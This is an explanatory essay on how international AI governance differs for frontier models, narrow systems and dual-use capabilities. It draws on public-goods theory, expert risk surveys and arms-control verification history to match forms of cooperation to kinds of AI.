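# How International Coordination Differs for Frontier AI Models, Narrow AI Systems and Dual-Use Capabilities

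## Kinds of AI and forms of international cooperation

International coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements through which states jointly manage effects of AI that none of them can manage alone. Some already exist, such as joint scientific reports and export controls on advanced chips. Others are still proposals, most notably a limit, verified by inspection, on how powerful a model anyone may train. All of them face the difficulty that "AI" covers software that looks for tumours in a scan, models that design proteins, and assistants that write code and can also break into a network. An arrangement that works for one of these may do nothing for another, or may impose burdens that outweigh the problem it addresses.

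A frontier general-purpose model is among the most capable of its time, can do many kinds of task, and takes a very large amount of computation to train. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is an example. A narrow system, such as Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting model GraphCast, does one task or works in one field. A dual-use capability serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, companies hire testers to break into their computer networks and find weak points, while criminals break in to steal. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts.

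Claude Mythos Preview is itself a general-purpose model, so the three terms overlap. "Frontier general-purpose" and "narrow" describe kinds of system, while "dual-use" describes a capability that either kind may have. A general-purpose model has many harmless abilities alongside the risky one, so the developer has to sort users and requests. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

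Narrow systems with dual-use capabilities often have no such gatekeeper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. The analysis also examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### AI is not one thing

In *The myth of the monolith*, written for the Brookings Institution, Kerry and Mishra (2025) argue against treating AI as a single subject. They sorted the public leaderboards of the website Papers with Code, which cover more than 20,000 tasks, into a tree of domains that includes medical diagnosis, robotics and game-playing. Language models account for only a small part of this tree. They note that most systems for self-driving cars and medical imaging are specialised models, and that a model that predicts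 how proteins fold carries different risks from one that writes text and needs different tests. Their advice is for national AI plans, but the reasoning also applies to diplomacy, because a single "AI agreement" would have to set one rule for things that differ in their risks, makers and users.

However, a tree of benchmarks shows what researchers measure, which is a poor guide to what governments need from one another. A tumour detector and a fraud detector sit on different branches, but a national regulator can approve or withdraw either one, so cooperation on them would probably look much the same. The branches are not fixed either. Kerry and Mishra report that generative AI tools are taking over work that firms used to give to specialised systems, including facial recognition and medical imaging.

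Sources differ on which AI systems count as general and which as narrow. Kerry and Mishra use AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, as their standard example of narrow AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, lists AlphaFold 3 and the genome model Evo 2 as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many tasks. Both descriptions are fair, but for international cooperation the field seems to matter more than the number of tasks within it. AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 belong with the narrow systems on that basis, because they work only on biological material and the harm they could do would also be biological.

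### Five properties that matter to states

What a government needs from other governments depends less on the technique behind an AI system than on how many developers can build it, what they need to build it, how broad the harm is, whether the harm crosses borders, and whether anyone can recall the system after release. The right-hand column of the table describes a narrow system with a dual-use capability. Frontier models now have dual-use capabilities too.

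| | Frontier general-purpose model | Ordinary narrow system (radiology software) | Narrow system with a dual-use capability (biological design tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable developers | Around a dozen companies | Hundreds of firms | Developers in dozens of countries |
| Resources needed | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Within reach of a small firm | Far less computation than a frontier model |
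| Breadth of harm | Many sectors at once | Patients of the clinics that use it | One kind of harm, possibly very large |
| Reach across borders | High: users everywhere depend on a few models | Low: regulators approve it country by country | High: both the tool and a pathogen can travel |
| Can release be undone? | Only if the developer has kept the weights private | Usually: a regulator can order a recall | Often not: many tools are free to download |

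Money explains much of the top two rows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Company budgets are far larger because they also cover research and running models for customers. *Leading AI companies*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

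Few companies can pay such sums. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names the five American developers with the most computing power: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. It also notes that the leading Chinese laboratories compete with less, so a ranking by computing power understates how many developers matter. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold used in EU law. They came from twelve developers in the United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI also looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with that much computation and found none.

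By contrast, AI medical devices come from hundreds of manufacturers. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,430 AI devices from 740 manufacturers up to December 2025, according to a count led by radiologist Pouyan Golshani and reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. About two-thirds of the manufacturers had only one device, and radiology accounted for 76% of the devices. A group of a dozen companies could not represent this industry, but the industry hardly needs one because a regulator already reviews each product before it reaches patients.

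Frontier models tend to have both broad uses and wide reach. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, and a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. The state where the harm occurs may have no authority over the developer, which may also move to wherever the rules are laxest. A faulty AI system for reading medical scans can also do grave harm, but only to patients of the hospitals that bought it. Biological AI tools have a narrow field but a wide reach, since an outbreak would not stop at the border of the country where someone designed the pathogen.

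The bottom row of the table concerns how a developer releases a system more than what kind of system it is. A model's weights are the trained parameters that make it work. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrict the model or switch it off. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

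This also makes the small number of frontier developers less reassuring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. By June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap since January at about four months. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in October. So a dozen companies may decide who first has a dangerous capability, but they have much less control over who has it half a year later.

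### Seven forms of cooperation and what they cost

International cooperation constrains national sovereignty, leaves governments less room to experiment with their own rules, and can take years to negotiate. Cooperation on AI often also requires states to give up some secrecy, and a state that shows others what its models can do, or how its companies trained them, may be giving away an advantage. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, shows how heavily the field borrows from older treaties and agencies. Most of what it borrows fits one of seven formats, which range roughly from least to most demanding for states.

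Scientific assessment is the least demanding form of cooperation, because governments commission experts to establish what is known and nobody has to act on the result. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has 195 member states and takes no position on what they should do. But an IPCC assessment takes six to seven years, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date on the day it appeared, as Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. Even an annual report is hard to keep current, as the shrinking gap between open and closed models shows. An assessment of AI also needs information that companies hold privately, whereas climate scientists can work largely from published research.

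An incident channel is an agreed line through which states warn each other of serious events. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a precedent. A state that uses one has to admit an embarrassing failure, but it does not have to open its laboratories. States therefore give up little, which probably helps explain why the United States and China could agree on a channel for AI in September 2026. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies that channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure with no means of verification or enforcement.

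How well a communication channel works depends on how far its users agree about what to report through it. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Nuclear regulators share a scale for the severity of events, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses it as the precedent for an agreed classification of AI risks.

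Under a norm of use, states agree that nobody may use a technology in certain ways, but they do not restrict who may have it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty, for example, forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit but does not forbid them to have rockets. States give up almost no secrecy under a norm alone, because it involves no inspections. They give up little freedom of action if no government much wanted to do what the norm forbids, but a lot if several did. In that case, the norm is also hard to trust without inspections.

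Common standards with mutual recognition reach further into domestic law. States agree on minimum requirements and accept each other's certificates. Civil aviation works this way through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states. ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. It publishes the results of its safety audits but shares the results of its security audits only with members. AI negotiators might find this compromise between openness and secrecy useful. The Carnegie Endowment doubts that one agency could do the same for AI, which it considers more like electricity than aviation. It would prefer that existing bodies write the standards for their own sectors.

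A study by von Ingersleben, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, found that American and Chinese engineers readily work together on technical AI standards despite their countries' rivalry, but that the two governments are much less willing to work together on ethical standards.

A supplier group is a set of exporting states that agree on which goods and technologies to license. Examples include the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods. Members keep their secrets and decide on each licence themselves, but they lose sales, and states outside the group lose access without having had a vote. A supplier group also needs goods that can be stopped at a border. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that export controls work reasonably well on physical, traceable goods, but that published model weights "resemble encryption more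 than centrifuges". If that is right, a supplier group could control the chips that train and run models, but could do very little about a model whose weights are already online.

A state that accepts a verified limit gives up some sovereignty and secrecy, because it promises to stay below a threshold and lets others check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. States rarely accept such terms without getting something in return. Stafford and Trager, whose work the Institute for Law & AI reviews, interpret the treaty as a bargain in which countries that are behind stop competing in exchange for access to the technology.

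The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build. The IAEA dates from 1957 but gained its strongest inspection powers only in 1997. AI still lacks the basic parts of such a system. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, leaves verification methods and the response to cheating to future work. The Straits Times quotes Brookings fellow Kyle Chan as calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

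Joint development means that states build the technology together. It is among the more demanding forms of cooperation for frontier AI because every partner would need some access to the shared model, which could then leak from any of them. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is among the least controversial international bodies, but particle physics involves few secrets for its members to lose. The extreme version of joint development is the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. Some writers have proposed a similar monopoly for advanced AI, which would require participating states to give up their own programmes.

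The ranking is rough, and a cheap format can be the right one, depending on the kind of AI. A certificate that other countries recognise would suit a small firm that wants to sell its scan-reading software abroad, but it would do nothing about a genome model that anyone can already download. Inspectors might be worth the expense for watching a dozen frontier developers, but sending them to 740 device makers would make no sense.

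## How many states must cooperate, and on what

An agreement between states needs inspectors only if some members would gain by breaking it. In *Coordination and collaboration*, the political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) used this point to distinguish two situations in which states do better by deciding together. In coordination, every state wants a common rule, and any state that departs from it immediately hurts itself. In collaboration, all states would benefit if everyone kept the rule, but each would benefit even more by cheating while the others comply.

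*Why Nations Cooperate* (Stein, 1990) uses air traffic control as an example of coordination. Under ICAO rules, control centres must always have enough English speakers on duty to direct pilots who do not speak the local language. A pilot gains nothing from being impossible to understand, so nobody has to police the rule. States may still bargain hard over which rule to adopt. Stein compares a traffic rule that lets the car on the right go first, which favours every driver some of the time, with a rule that Cadillacs go before Volkswagens. Technical standards can resemble the Cadillac rule, because a government would like other countries to switch to the standard its own companies already use.

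Slowing a race to build frontier models is a problem of collaboration. Suppose that two states each rank the possible outcomes like this, from best to worst:

1. The rival slows down and we race on.
2. Both slow down.
3. Both race.
4. We slow down and the rival races on.

Each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race even though both would prefer that both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to escape it has to define cheating precisely and let each side detect it quickly. Stein's example is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

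However, this ranking is an assumption. A government that expected even the winner of a race to suffer a disaster would rank "both slow down" first. It would slow down if it were sure its rival would too, so an agreement would mainly have to reassure it. At the other extreme, a government might care only about its lead over its rival. Stein concludes that such competitors have no common interest on which to build an agreement. Whether the United States and China could agree to slow down depends a good deal on how their leaders rank these outcomes.

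A coordination problem can also turn into a collaboration problem. For decades, countries claimed unused radio frequencies and registered them. As the number of countries grew, latecomers risked getting no frequency, and some preferred broadcasting with interference to not broadcasting at all. The same could happen to a common safety test for AI. States might readily adopt the test while it is only a shared way to measure safety, but they would have a reason to cheat once models had to pass it to be sold abroad.

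### Five kinds of global public good

The economist Scott Barrett's typology of global public goods is more useful than Stein's distinction for working out how many states an agreement needs. A public good is something that nobody can be prevented from enjoying, and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. A stable climate is a global example. Every country benefits whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay, and there is no world government to tax them.

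*Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) sorts these goods into five types. Three of them differ in how countries' contributions combine, and *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) gives their formulas. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries.

| Type | Amount that everyone gets | Who must take part | Is enforcement hard? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | One capable country or group | Not normally | Safety research that anyone can copy |
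| Weakest link | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Everyone | Usually | Screening of dangerous orders |
| Aggregate effort | x₁ + … + xₙ | Most of the large contributors | Yes | Fixing flaws in widely used software |
| Mutual restraint | Depends on states not doing something | Everyone able to do it | Yes | Slowing a race |
| Coordination | Depends on states doing the same thing | Enough states to make the rule worth following | No | Technical standards |

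Suppose three countries contribute 1, 4 and 10 units of effort. Everyone gets 10 units if the good depends on the best effort, 15 if it depends on the total and only 1 if it depends on the weakest link. If a donor then pays for one more unit in the country that contributes least, the supply of a weakest-link good doubles to 2, an aggregate-effort good rises from 15 to 16 and a single-best-effort good stays at 10. A government with money to spend on AI safety abroad would therefore need to know which type of good it was funding.

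In Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, Barrett uses asteroid deflection as an example of a global public good that depends on a single best effort. One country could deflect an asteroid, and would have good reason to do it alone. Safety research is similar in that one laboratory's discovery can help everyone who reads about it.

Smallpox is Barrett's example of a weakest-link problem. The last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country still had a government that could help. That government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that eradication would have succeeded without a government there. So the state that is the weakest link may be willing but unable to do its part, in which case it needs help more than punishment.

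Screening DNA orders works similarly. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen, but a customer whom one company refuses can try another. Everyone's protection therefore depends on the least careful company. Biological design tools raise the same problem, because a single tool without safeguards can serve users in any country.

Experiments give some reason for optimism about cooperation on weakest-link problems. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that players left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule. This makes sense because a player who shirks under the weakest-link rule also lowers their own reward.

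*All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports an experiment in which players had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. The uncertainty did little harm when their contributions were added together, but a lot under a weakest-link rule, where the lowest contribution decided the result. Non-binding pledges helped, especially under that rule. Nobody knows exactly how much DNA screening is enough either, so even voluntary pledges by DNA companies may be worth having. But the players all had something to contribute, which may not be true of a state without a working government.

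Aggregate efforts depend heavily on treaty design. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, threatened countries outside it with trade sanctions once enough others had joined. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change required cuts from only 38 countries and left more than 150 free to do nothing. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, accepts his contrast between the two but points out that the chemicals that damage the ozone layer had cheap substitutes, while fossil fuels did not. Frontier AI models also have no cheap substitute, so a clause modelled on Montreal's sanctions would probably not be enough to make states give them up.

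### Where AI safety fits

Writers who apply these ideas to AI disagree about what type of good safety is. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2016) considers a future in which governments control the development of AI far more intelligent than people. Grace classifies the technical problem of making such a system safe as a single best effort, and expects that some government would make a serious attempt at it if there were no race. Grace thinks it would be harder to stop a country from keeping the benefits for itself, which requires mutual restraint. As a model, Grace suggests the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even when a nuclear power was at war with a state that had none.

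Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, divide safety work differently. They treat breakthroughs, such as better ways to prove mathematically that a system meets its specification (formal verification), as a single best effort. Basic safety measures and monitoring are a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Shared standards for assessing safety are an aggregate effort that needs wide participation, partly so that developers do not move to countries with laxer rules. That reason fits a weakest-link problem better, since one lax country might be enough to attract developers.

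This list omits mutual restraint, although Blomquist and colleagues describe competition between states as a prisoner's dilemma. The omission matters most for frontier models, where a state that fears losing a race may not use the safety methods it already has.

De Neufville and Seth Baum take a third approach in a review that de Neufville (2021) summarises in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*. They start from whether each actor's interests match those of the group, rather than from Barrett's types. Interests mostly match when developers want a common software platform, but may conflict in a race. They also consider whether a supplier can exclude people who don't pay. If it can, and if one customer's use leaves no less for the next, a private market may be enough. For example, a company doesn't need a treaty to sell software that monitors AI systems. De Neufville and Baum see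 a place for regulation, markets and self-organisation by developers, but do not think any one of them can solve every problem.

Much of the disagreement arises because the three works address different stages of safety work. One laboratory can develop a vaccine, but eradicating a disease requires vaccination in every country where it spreads. Likewise, one developer may discover a safety method, but every developer whose model could do serious harm then has to use it. If the method is expensive or slows them down, each will also want to know that its rivals are using it. A single project can therefore begin as a best-effort problem, become a weakest-link problem and end as a problem of mutual restraint, and publishing the method solves only the first and easiest of these.

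### When safety research also helps a rival

Some safety work may not qualify as a public good. Anyone can reuse a published result, but the researchers and computing power that produced it are scarce, and those who control them can keep others from using them. The knowledge may also be dangerous to share. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer can also make it more capable. For instance, research into how a model works internally may help its developer both supervise it and build a more powerful one.

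They suggest that states can share some work at little risk, including testing protocols, incident response procedures and mechanisms for shutting a system down. Other work, such as making models more reliable or supervising them on tasks that people struggle to judge, is harder to separate from improving capabilities. A useful test is whether the work would help a rival that cared nothing about safety. An incident reporting form would not help such a rival, but a training method that made models follow instructions more reliably would, and it might also have military uses.

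This weakens the case for treating technical safety as a single best effort. If a state keeps its best method secret, other states are left with the best published method. But secrecy could also harm the secretive state, because an accident with a rival's model could affect it too. Blomquist and colleagues propose trusted intermediaries or partial disclosure as a compromise. Sharing would still be worthwhile whenever the reduction in risk from the rival's accidents outweighed the advantage the rival gained.

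States may neglect even the work that is safe to share. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect joint plans for when prevention fails. Such plans would benefit almost everyone a little, but a few organisations would have to pay for them. This ordinary public goods problem arises even when there are no secrets to protect.

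A further objection, from Blomquist and colleagues, is that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few developers and states that could do most about it may escape blame. Poorer countries may also object because they suspect that safety rules will slow their development, as many feared limits on emissions would during climate negotiations. Negotiators responded by including the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the climate convention, and an AI agreement might need something similar.

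Anomaly raises a more basic difficulty. Barrett counts international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, but many people do not want such bans or have no opinion about them. Slowing AI presents the same problem, because a government that expects faster progress to cure diseases sees a slowdown as a loss, even if others call it a public good.

### Three actors or three hundred

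The number of actors matters because small risks add up. Suppose each actor able to cause a disaster has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all n actors get through the year safely is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The 1% figure is invented, but the formula can be used to compare what different agreements could achieve.

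| Situation | Chance of at least one disaster in a year |
|---|---|
| 3 actors | 3.0% |
| 300 actors | 95.1% |
| 300 actors, 3 of them perfectly safe | 94.9% |
| 300 actors, 290 of them perfectly safe | 9.6% |
| 300 actors, each with a risk of 0.01% instead of 1% | 3.0% |

If only three actors have a dangerous capability, an agreement among them can cover the whole risk. They would have good reason to make one, since even a 3% annual risk adds up to about 26% over ten years. But making those three perfectly safe would barely reduce the total risk if 300 actors had the capability. An agreement among a few actors is therefore most useful while few have the capability, and for frontier models that period may last only months.

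A universal regime has the opposite problem. Even if an agreement made 290 of the 300 actors perfectly safe, the remaining risk would still be about three times that of the original three actors. Negotiators could try to win over the last ten, who are probably the hardest to persuade. They could also try to keep the number of capable actors from reaching 300, for example by controlling the supplies those actors need. A third option is to develop defences that protect against all the actors at once, such as better vaccines. To bring the total risk back to 3%, those defences would have to cut each actor's risk to a hundredth of its current level.

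This example is close to a weakest-link problem, because one reckless actor can ruin the result however careful the others are. It differs in that an improvement by any actor still helps a little.

Treating the actors as independent leaves out several effects. If all 300 ran copies of one flawed model, they might all fail together. In the extreme case, the chance of any disaster in a year would be only 1%, but all 300 actors would have one at once. Actors also influence one another. A race can make all of them less careful, while a well-publicised accident might make them more careful. And when 290 suppliers begin to turn away suspicious customers, those customers will go to the other ten.

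The ten that stay outside an agreement are also unlikely to be average, since they may have refused to join because they did not want to take precautions. If each had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be about 40% instead of 10%.

### Which risks experts consider most severe

The most extensive recent attempt to quantify such risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. In late 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part in three rounds covering 24 risks. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next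 five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very expensive cyberattack could count even if nobody died.

Five risks had the highest average severity, with almost no difference between them. Assuming governments and companies take no new measures, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18% for the concentration of power, 16.6% for competition between developers or states and 12.8% for false information. These risks call for different kinds of cooperation. Competition requires mutual restraint, while weapons and cyberattacks are often closer to a weakest-link problem. The concentration of power resembles Grace's worry about who keeps the benefits, and better safety research would not solve it.

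The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The estimate fell to 7% for competition but only to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. This might mean that the experts consider a race easier to manage than misuse, but the evidence is weak. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

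Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates, because they did not ask about the risks jointly and the outcomes are probably correlated. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The individual estimates may also be too high, because the participants were specialists in AI risk, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good track record do. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America.

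The experts held developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies most responsible for addressing nearly all the risks. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave them much less responsibility. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which governments should act. For frontier models, the few governments with jurisdiction over leading developers can do the most.

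## What can be checked without giving away secrets

Mutual restraint works only if each side can find out whether the other is cheating. States could make this easy by letting foreign inspectors go wherever they like, but they seldom do, because an inspector who confirms that a military base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that it exposes weaknesses. In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the first state keeps its promise if

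[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right side is the state's expected gain from cheating, which is the chance λ that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, times the value G of the new weapons, minus the cost k of the attempt. The left side is its expected loss, where S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. The cheater loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other state detects it, which happens with probability τ.

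Suppose that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. To deter cheating, the watching state must detect at least 33% of failed attempts if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and 88% if the chance is 20%. Suppose also that satellites and spies alone would detect 20% of failed attempts, and that any inspections that raised this above 60% would reveal so much that the watching state would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. The two states could then use inspections to limit the slower weapon, which requires 33% detection, but they could not limit the faster one at all, because it requires 88%.

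These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the two states in the model could always reach a deal if inspections gave away nothing else. However tempting it was to cheat, the states could admit more inspectors.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. However, Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had concealed the old programmes also protected him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of these sites. American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

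A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, but the Iraqi case shows why a state might not trust one. Negotiators can also leave the most sensitive sites out of an agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors wide access to reactors and centrifuge plants, but not to the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

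### Telling uses apart and protecting everything else

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain which ones, using two properties, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. It has four attributes:

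- Physical characteristics: a warship differs from a freighter in size and shape, but some biological agents are microscopic.
- Development pathways: military and civilian versions may need different equipment, or the same factory may be able to make both.
- Deployment patterns: in the 1970s, the superpowers launched spacecraft from open pads but kept many of their missiles in underground silos.
- Conversion speed: if a state needs a long time to turn a civilian product into a weapon, others have time to notice.

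Integration is how widely a technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. It depends on the technology's range of uses and its marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread further. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspection gives away. An inspector who checks a drone factory for armed drones could also learn about valuable commercial power systems and the country's capacity to build other military drones. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about tanks or aircraft.

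Combining the two properties gives four predictions. The table also shows how many historical cases fall in each cell and how many of them led to some kind of agreement.

| | Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Military and civilian uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Low integration | Permissive zone: best prospects. 2 cases, 2 with agreements | Detection constraint: modest prospects, with intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities. 6 cases, 3 with agreements |
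| High integration | Disclosure constraint: modest prospects, with monitoring by intelligence services or tightly limited inspections. 16 cases, 16 with agreements | Dead zone: worst prospects, because the necessary inspections would reveal too much. 5 cases, 1 with an agreement |

### Testing the predictions on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. They left out components such as microprocessors, support systems such as railways, and methods of production. This gave them 24 technologies. They counted five of these twice (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) because they had changed so much, which makes 29 cases.

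For each case, Vaynman and Volpe wrote a history and rated the attributes. Their codebook has no formula for combining the ratings, so the researcher judges which attributes matter most and then scores distinguishability and integration as high or low, with separate integration scores for military and civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe then examined whether states had reached an agreement, how those states monitored it, and what the obstacles were if talks failed.

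They count 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for the theory and one, biotechnology since 1953, as moderate support. They call the other five neutral because states had other reasons not to limit early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, and victors forced defeated countries to accept the limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes.

Interwar naval treaties show how states can limit a technology without inspections. The Washington and London treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. Ships have many military and commercial uses, so foreign inspectors in a shipyard might have learned a lot. But inspectors were not needed, because battleships had heavy armour and large guns and took years to build, mostly in the open. The British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. A navy might have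 hidden a small excess in tonnage, but this would have made little difference.

Nuclear material is the opposite case. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and a country with a large civilian programme needs little further investment to start making weapons. As an American official wrote in 1967, a state could often find another's nuclear facilities by itself, but it usually needed inspections to tell what happened inside them. States accepted inspections because nuclear technology is largely separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but only nuclear ones. They also saw an advantage in letting the Soviet Union confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

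Anti-satellite weapons presented both problems. Until about 1970, American intelligence could tell scientific satellites from military ones fairly well, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty needed no inspections. Later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. Satellites had also become essential to armed forces and commerce. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989, although the superpowers agreed on missile limits in the same period.

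In the table, states reached agreements in all 18 cases where military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart, but in only 4 of the 11 where they are hard to tell apart. Distinguishability therefore seems to matter more than integration. The theory does not predict this, since Vaynman and Volpe expect modest prospects in both mixed cells. The comparison is rough, because "agreement" covers everything from a ban on one use to a treaty with permanent inspectors.

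The coding is also open to dispute. Vaynman and Volpe score aircraft as highly distinguishable throughout their history, but Coe and Vaynman argue that interwar limits on air forces failed because military aviation was hard to tell from civilian aviation. The two works also differ on why the superpowers could agree to limit long-range missiles in the 1970s after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but argue that missiles had also become easier to tell from space rockets. Vaynman co-wrote both works, so even one expert's reading of the same history can support different scores. It would be useful to know whether researchers who did not devise the theory would code the cases the same way.

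### Splitting AI up

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that military AI belongs in the dead zone. They expect military and civilian systems to differ mainly in their code, so a rival would need access to a system's inner workings to tell them apart. AI is also likely to become part of many other weapons and products, so states would fear that this access would expose those too.

Some advise governing behaviour instead of capabilities. States would then have to observe only what a rival does with AI, not what it has developed, but they could respond only after the damage was done. The Center for New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* is less pessimistic about traditional limits. It argues that any arms control for AI is likely to be difficult but may be possible in some cases under the right conditions.

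Vaynman and Volpe's evidence does not establish that AI belongs in the dead zone. AI is not among the 24 technologies they study, and it might not qualify because they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons. They also treat AI as a single technology. Their method gives more varied results when applied to separate kinds of AI, although some of the placements are disputable.

| Kind of AI | Are permitted and forbidden uses easy to tell apart? | What could inspections expose? | Likely cell |
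|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Fairly, if the rule concerns size; no, if it concerns purpose | Commercial and military secrets | Disclosure constraint or dead zone |
| Biological design tools | No | Mostly trade secrets | Detection constraint or dead zone |
| Cyber capability | No | Commercial and military secrets | Dead zone |
| Sector systems | Usually | Mostly one firm's trade secrets | Permissive zone, with exceptions |

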